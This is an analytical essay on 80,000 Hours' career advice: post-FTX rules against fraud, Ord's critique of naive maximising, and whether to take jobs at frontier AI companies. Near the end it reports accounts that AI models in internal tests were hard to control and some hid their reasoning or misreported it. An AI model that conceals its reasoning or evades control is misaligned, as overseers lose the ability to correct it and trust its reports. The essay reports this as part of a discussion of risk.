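Its remedy is to look at a decision from several points of view, including conventional wisdom, and to seek out the best arguments against a plan. A good option looks good from many points of view, or excellent from one and roughly neutral from the rest. The last rule is to avoid anything that seems crazy from some reasonable perspective. This rule would have stopped Bankman-Fried, but it depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. Many sensible people once thought it was crazy to worry about human extinction from AI, and 80,000 Hours recommended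 working to prevent it anyway.

Successful people also hear less criticism, because their colleagues become reluctant to challenge them. 80,000 Hours therefore advises leaders to set up a board and find co-founders who will stand up to them, before they feel the need.

### Bright lines

In its revised article on harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours goes further and names acts that people shouldn't commit for the greater good: fraud while earning to give, dishonest pitches, covering up for important people, and violent protest.

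The 2017 threshold for outweighing harm could not have ruled out theft on its own. Using the values in the finance example, stealing from average American customers to buy bed nets does 80 times as much good as harm, before counting any hidden harms. That fails the 2017 test, which requires a ratio of 100 when people are used without their consent. But a thief who believes they have found a charity 30% better than bed nets would get past 100, and someone who thinks mainly about future generations would arrive at far larger numbers. The 2017 article did advise people to follow simple rules in practice, and the new list spells out some of them.

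Todd argued for such rules in 2023, in reflections he described as his personal views. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences can question any norm, and a small violation never looks very bad. People also deceive themselves, especially when the stakes seem huge, so they need rules simple enough to see when they are breaking one. He suggested never doing something that seems clearly wrong to common sense, even if it might have a large positive impact. He admitted that it is hard to write simple rules that still work in unusual situations.

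Common sense is often mistaken, as 80,000 Hours believes it is about factory farming. But Todd's rule only forbids acts that common sense condemns, so it doesn't require anyone to eat factory-farmed meat. The rule would cause problems where common sense condemns something harmless or admirable, as it has with many acts of civil disobedience.

Todd also stopped treating members of the effective altruism community as more trustworthy than average. His working assumption became that more than 1% of them might be dangerous, meaning ambitious and capable but also reckless, deceptive or self-deluded. He estimated that the community had fewer than 5,000 members, so 1% would be a few dozen people at most. At that rate, a random group of 100 members would have about a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous person.

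He thought the typical member was still probably more honest than average, but nobody could reliably tell who the exceptions were, and he now thought the community judged character no better than anyone else. He wanted stronger boards, basic accounting controls and more attention to small signs of dishonesty. He also advised looking harder at people on your own side who seem to be doing unusually well. He saw little reason to worry about moderate earning to give, such as working as a software engineer and donating part of the salary.

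### Ord on maximising and integrity

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, discussed these problems with Wiblin in June 2023, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released that September. He asked listeners to imagine choosing between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. A strict maximiser says that saving 100 is the only right choice. Ord thinks the important thing is to avoid saving only one, since the other two options are almost equally good.

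The last step towards the maximum is likely to require the greatest sacrifice. People who want more of something begin with the options that gain a lot for little sacrifice, so the options left at the end add little and sacrifice a great deal elsewhere. A new runner gets fitter and happier as their times improve, but a runner who will give up anything for the fastest possible time may lose their career and their relationships. Someone who stops a little short of the maximum loses almost nothing by their own standard, and avoids most of the damage if that standard has left something out.

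Ord thinks this applies even to a person who is certain that only happiness matters, because they have to work with people who disagree. He also distinguishes what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, needn't calculate the happiness from each act. Someone who does will make biased calculations, and may conclude that taking a friend's belongings would increase total happiness. If honest habits lead to better results, a utilitarian should adopt them.

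In Ord's model, careers and charities can differ by a factor of 10,000 in how much they achieve, but nobody is 10,000 times as virtuous as anyone else. He treats character as a multiplier on a person's impact, mostly between −1 and +1, with perhaps a 3 for a saint. Wiblin suggested 0.3 or 0.4 for a typical person. A founder at −0.2 does a little harm with a company worth $1 million and a thousand times as much with one worth $1 billion, so making such a person more ambitious makes the world worse.

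The figures are guesses, but the model shows why a few bad people can matter so much. Suppose 99% of a community has a multiplier of 0.35 and 1% has −1. If everyone has equal resources, the average is about 0.34, only slightly below what it would be without the bad members. But if the 1% controls more than about 26% of the resources, the community does net harm. Bankman-Fried was the community's largest new source of money, so his character mattered far more than his share of the membership would suggest.

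A single number can't capture a person's character, and nobody can measure it in advance. Ord advised being more careful about joining or promoting people whose integrity seems doubtful, and being willing to share those doubts when asked.

### Philosophy or ordinary fraud?

Bankman-Fried's own statements support the case against the philosophy. He called himself a utilitarian, explained his career in terms of expected value, and endorsed a gamble that most people would think insane. Ord worried that Bankman-Fried had been a naive utilitarian who heard the warnings about rules and integrity but thought they were just good public relations. A community that admired large donations may also have encouraged him, and its good reputation helped him win trust.

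People who have never read moral philosophy also commit this kind of fraud, such as traders who can't face admitting a loss and take other people's money to win it back. Ord and Wiblin both thought pride, shame and error were at least as plausible an explanation as any moral theory. Ord also pointed out that Bankman-Fried's parents had brought him up on utilitarianism before he heard of effective altruism. Todd blamed an aggressive personality, weak governance and ordinary human failings more than ideas.

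All three stressed that the fraud made no sense even for someone who cared only about consequences, because it was likely to come out and effective altruism already had so much money that extra money would do less good. This is weaker evidence for their side than it looks. A naive optimiser is someone who calculates badly and leaves out the largest downsides, so the philosophical explanation also predicts a terrible bet.

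80,000 Hours had advised against harmful jobs in 2017 and against breaking ordinary norms in 2018. Bankman-Fried may have ignored this advice because he had a theory that justified doing so, or because he was the kind of person who ignores advice. Wiblin suspected that the few people most inclined to do wrong are the hardest to reach, and that giving the warnings twice as often would make little difference. Earning to give makes this problem worse, because people who become billionaires are disproportionately likely to enjoy risk and disregard caution.

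The collapse of FTX showed that a person who used the movement's language, and whom its leading organisations praised, could run an enormous fraud without those organisations noticing. But one case cannot show that the language made the fraud more likely. That would require comparing many financiers who hold the movement's views with many who don't. Outsiders missed the fraud too. In early 2022, about 40 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds that year at 1%.

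The two explanations also favour different reforms. Softer language about maximising would help only if ideas contributed, and only with readers who listen. Independent boards, proper accounts and checks on the people one promotes would help in either case. 80,000 Hours supported better governance across the movement, but most of its own revisions concerned the attitudes of individuals, because it writes career advice for individuals. Todd also became more sceptical of career plans that put someone in an influential position, in party politics or at an AI company, and rely on them to make a hard decision well at a crucial moment.

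## Jobs at AI companies as the hard case, 2023 to 2026

80,000 Hours' advice on harmful careers is harder to apply to frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, than it was to banks. The organisation thinks that one of these companies could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, but also that some of its readers can do more good working at these companies than anywhere else.

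A banker who donates does harm through the job and good through the donations, and can compare the two. A job at an AI company can both increase and reduce the same risk. A researcher who makes a model more reliable may prevent an accident, but may also help the company sell the model and build a stronger one sooner. It's often unclear whether such a job does more good than harm, let alone how much more.

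### How the review changed

80,000 Hours reviewed these jobs in June 2023 and concluded "it's complicated". It guessed that broadly speeding up AI is probably harmful because it leaves less time to make AI safe. But it thought many jobs improving what AI can do would be harmless, especially junior ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It admitted it was "really unclear" how such jobs fit its own test for harmful work. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend them anyway, and noted that on many moral views, failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one.

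For a companion article, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI. Eleven answered anonymously, and they disagreed. Because 80,000 Hours chose people for their range of views, the answers can show what the arguments are but not how many experts accept each one.

In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and board members lost their seats. In spring 2024, several senior people left the team working on how to control AI smarter than humans, reportedly because the team never got the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial pressure to stop departing staff from criticising it.

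In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) announced a rewrite that August and explained that the organisation was now more worried about these jobs. In the new version, "some" roles rather than "many" had a high potential for good. The list of drawbacks now included money and social pressure, which can make it harder to think clearly about risk. The 2023 version had counted the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage, but the new one advised readers not to make this a big reason for joining.

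The current online version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) mentions a few later events but still describes the leading companies "as of summer 2024". It says transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) could arrive "in the next few decades". The organisation now runs its job board on a much shorter timescale. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager says it is quite plausible that transformative AI will arrive within five years.

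80,000 Hours suggests that work done after a model's initial training is less likely to speed up AI progress than building larger models. This is outdated. Companies now mostly use reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, at that later stage, and Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that it is one of the techniques driving rapid gains. A reader who relies on the review could therefore take one of the jobs that speeds up AI the most.

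### Which jobs, and why

80,000 Hours favours jobs that directly target the risk:

- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend
- information security, which stops thieves from copying a model
- governance research, and company policies for releasing models safely

80,000 Hours thinks people in jobs at AI companies can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. They also have stronger models, more computing power and better-placed colleagues than they would outside AI companies.

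Most other jobs help the company succeed and so bring transformative AI closer. This applies to sales, fundraising and human resources as well as to research on more powerful models. 80,000 Hours advises against these jobs unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company's leadership. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a rapid increase in some of them, namely roles for bringing products to market.

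80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, which allows exceptions, is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them easier to control and also much more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. Slowing down can also backfire, because computing power may keep growing in the meantime and make later progress more sudden.

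The last exception is for an unusually responsible company that stays ahead of reckless ones. This exception is very hard to limit, since any company can call its rivals worse. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

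"If we don't build it, someone worse will" applies the replaceability argument to a whole company. 80,000 Hours backed away from that argument in 2015 and doesn't accept it from individuals here either. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. If so, an extra recruit means more work gets done.

Colleagues who believe in the company may also gradually persuade a newcomer, without any good argument, to take the risks less seriously. Pay is high and often rewards staying, so some people remain after they think they should leave ("golden handcuffs"). The researcher who left Anthropic said that senior employees are more concerned about the risks than junior ones. If he is right, pay may matter more than the change in beliefs, because the senior employees are worried and stay anyway.

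80,000 Hours tells readers to be ready to quit. It advises them to keep friends and savings outside the company, and the 2023 version of the advice suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months. It also tells them to watch for changes to their role. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other work.

### One researcher among 6,000

In a footnote, 80,000 Hours considers whether someone might take a slightly harmful AI job to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and character that help a person do more good later. One of the anonymous advisers it quotes observed that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field but might later become a leader in AI safety.

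The fraction is small, but the total harm may be enormous. Suppose the work of all 6,000 raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or about 13,000 for each of the 6,000. The adviser could reply that one extra person adds less than an equal share, but a researcher at a leading company probably has more effect than the average conference author.

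The adviser also said the argument doesn't apply to big actors, such as major labs or funders. 80,000 Hours is closer to a big actor than to a single job-seeker, because 60 readers following the same advice would add 1% to the field.

80,000 Hours is wary of the argument for taking these jobs to gain skills, because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and it generally recommends building skills elsewhere. But it thinks a total ban would be "too extreme and dogmatic", and says it has no final guidance on such trade-offs. Shorter timelines weaken the case for these jobs, since someone who spends three years doing harm to gain skills may have only a few years left to use them.

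### The job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, where these distinctions have to fit into a short listing. In 2022 a critic complained that the board mixed jobs that do good directly with jobs listed for career capital, without telling readers which were which. In his Twitter poll of about 140 people, 55% said they hadn't known about the mix and thought it was important. He accepted that it might sometimes be right to take a harmful job for the greater good, but he objected to sending other people into one without their knowledge. In September 2023 he wrote that changes to the board had mostly resolved the problem.

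The larger dispute began on 3 July 2024, when Raemon (2024) published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. He argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, citing its handling of the computing power it had promised and the agreements that silenced former staff. He thought some people might still do good there, but only with unusual skill and a clear view of what they were joining, and a public job board doesn't select for either.

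Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. He had already cut the OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles. That was a change from February, when a colleague had written that the board listed jobs at AI companies because even non-safety roles could be some readers' best next step. Barnes argued that security work is useful even at a reckless company, because it's better for everyone if nobody steals its models.

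The argument about security is strong, and Raemon didn't press the point. He was more worried about jobs that a company labels as safety work but that mainly improve its products. He thought there was a 60% chance that one listed alignment job was like this, and asked how Barnes would know. Barnes said he didn't expect the team descriptions to be outright lies. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if it changed its stated goal. Those checks are sensible, but a new recruit could spend a year in a mislabelled job before the first one revealed the problem.

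Other readers said people would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the disclaimer said, especially on a board that called its jobs "handpicked". One suggested separate sections for jobs at employers that 80,000 Hours supports and jobs that are useful despite the employer. Another compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency and said it had to be willing to publish bad ratings, because people had trusted what effective altruists said about FTX.

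In early July the job board said "we recommend" specific positions at OpenAI, but a month later Barnes had changed this to "we post". The new text also pointed readers to "concerns about doing harm" at all three leading companies and mentioned concerns about how OpenAI treated its staff. By March 2026 the board stated much more bluntly that 80,000 Hours did "not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI, though the same page listed 30 roles there.

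Those two statements are consistent, because OpenAI advertises far more than 30 jobs and the 30 were all in safety, policy or security. 80,000 Hours listed 39 roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI in November 2026, again only in those areas. It listed fewer at outside research groups, with 17 at FAR AI and five at Redwood Research.

In July 2026 the board stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because its manager thought AI now called for "all-hands-on-deck". It kept junior jobs in those areas, mainly as career capital for later work on AI, and promised to make this clearer. In August 2026 the critic from 2022 added a note to his old post saying that the board looked misleading again.

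### The case for always refusing

Some people think even the safety jobs are a mistake. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tells every software engineer who asks about working at a frontier AI company not to do it. He argues that companies use safety research to improve the next product and to excuse building it. He also argues that someone who joins to be a whistleblower may never become senior enough to see the important evidence, and can probably raise the alarm only once. In his view, people don't need these jobs for training either, since anyone good enough to be hired could already do useful research elsewhere.

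His point about training is persuasive for experienced researchers. His wider case depends on the companies being nowhere near solving alignment and on one more researcher not helping much. Someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable could accept most of his criticisms and still want good people working on it at the companies that build the models. If everyone who worries about the risk stays away, the companies will continue their work with staff who aren't worried about it.

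### The threshold when everyone's life is at stake

Suppose a job lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average. If the benefits must outweigh the harms by 100 to 1, the job would be acceptable as long as it caused fewer than 80 deaths. If future generations also count, almost no harm would be large enough to rule the job out.

80,000 Hours comes close to accepting this for national security. It says people in that field can't guarantee they will never do harm, "even very significant harm", and that protecting one country may come at the expense of another. But the American security establishment has a big effect on how AI develops. If someone there makes enough progress in reducing the risks, the benefits may well outweigh the harms. The job is also easier to justify if there is no better option.

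Many people could claim the same exception. Weapons development is on 80,000 Hours' list of jobs that are probably too harmful, but a weapons engineer may sincerely believe that deterrence prevents nuclear war. People who build frontier AI can say they are keeping it out of worse hands. Nobody choosing a career knows whether they will make "sufficient progress".

80,000 Hours' best reply is its warning that the ratios assume certainty. The reply is especially strong for AI jobs, because a person may be wrong about whether the job lowers the risk of extinction at all. If the job either lowers that risk by one in a million or raises it by the same amount, the number of lives at stake cancels out, and the ratio depends only on how likely the job is to help.

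| Chance that the job lowers the risk | Expected benefit divided by expected harm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

To reach a ratio of 100, a person would have to be slightly more than 99% sure that the job helps. Hardly anyone could honestly claim to be that sure about a job that speeds up AI. The claim is easier to believe about a job protecting a model from theft.

When the ratio is below 100, the other parts of the test apply, and they conflict. Any acceleration an alignment researcher causes is a side effect, so a ratio between 2 and 5 might be enough. But the people who bear the risk haven't consented to it, which usually counts against a job. 80,000 Hours doesn't say which consideration should take priority.

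The reply works less well for national security, where the harm may be of a different kind from the benefit. An official whose work contributes to 50 deaths, but who believes it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, gets a benefit-to-harm ratio of 160. If the true figure is one in a billion, the ratio is 0.16. Nobody can measure effects that small or be highly confident that their job qualifies for the exception. The exception would almost never apply if 80,000 Hours enforced its own demand for high confidence, while accepting a sincere guess would let so many people qualify that the rule would have little effect.

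### What Todd and company staff say now

Benjamin Todd published a rewritten edition of his book *80,000 Hours* in May 2026. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview about the book on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he still called the choice of whether to work at an AI company "complicated". He said AI companies are among the best places in the world for alignment research, partly because staff can put their ideas into practice, but he pointed out that Redwood Research had done important work from outside. He attributed much of the disagreement to differing views of how likely a catastrophe is.

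He also told listeners to question their motives, since it's very convenient to conclude that the best way to help the world is a well-paid job at a famous company. He had already become sceptical of plans that rely on one person making a hard decision well. He recommended finding friends who will challenge you, and giving them a written commitment about what you will do if certain things happen. He said that most people can't join a company they consider reckless and improve it, and that those who disagree with its mission tend to leave within a couple of years. Still, he found it frightening to imagine leading companies with nobody inside who worried about safety.

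*What should you do next?*, a page accompanying 80,000 Hours' 2026 video about OpenAI, tells people who already work at AI companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI: current employees who won commitments about the company's political activities, a former employee who joined the British government's AI Security Institute, and another who founded a forecasting group.

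More than two dozen sources told Mills in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest models are safe to release. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

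The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common their view is among thousands of employees. But their account makes safety jobs inside these companies look more valuable, since outsiders can't study a model that a company hasn't released. It also makes the other jobs harder to defend, because 80,000 Hours' rule against speeding up AI applies as long as nobody knows how to build it safely, and by this account even the people closest to the models don't know how.

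Todd's written commitments would be difficult to keep at an AI company. Someone who promised a friend in 2024 to resign if their company built a model it couldn't control might now have to decide whether that has happened. The friend can't see the model, so they would have to trust the employee's account.
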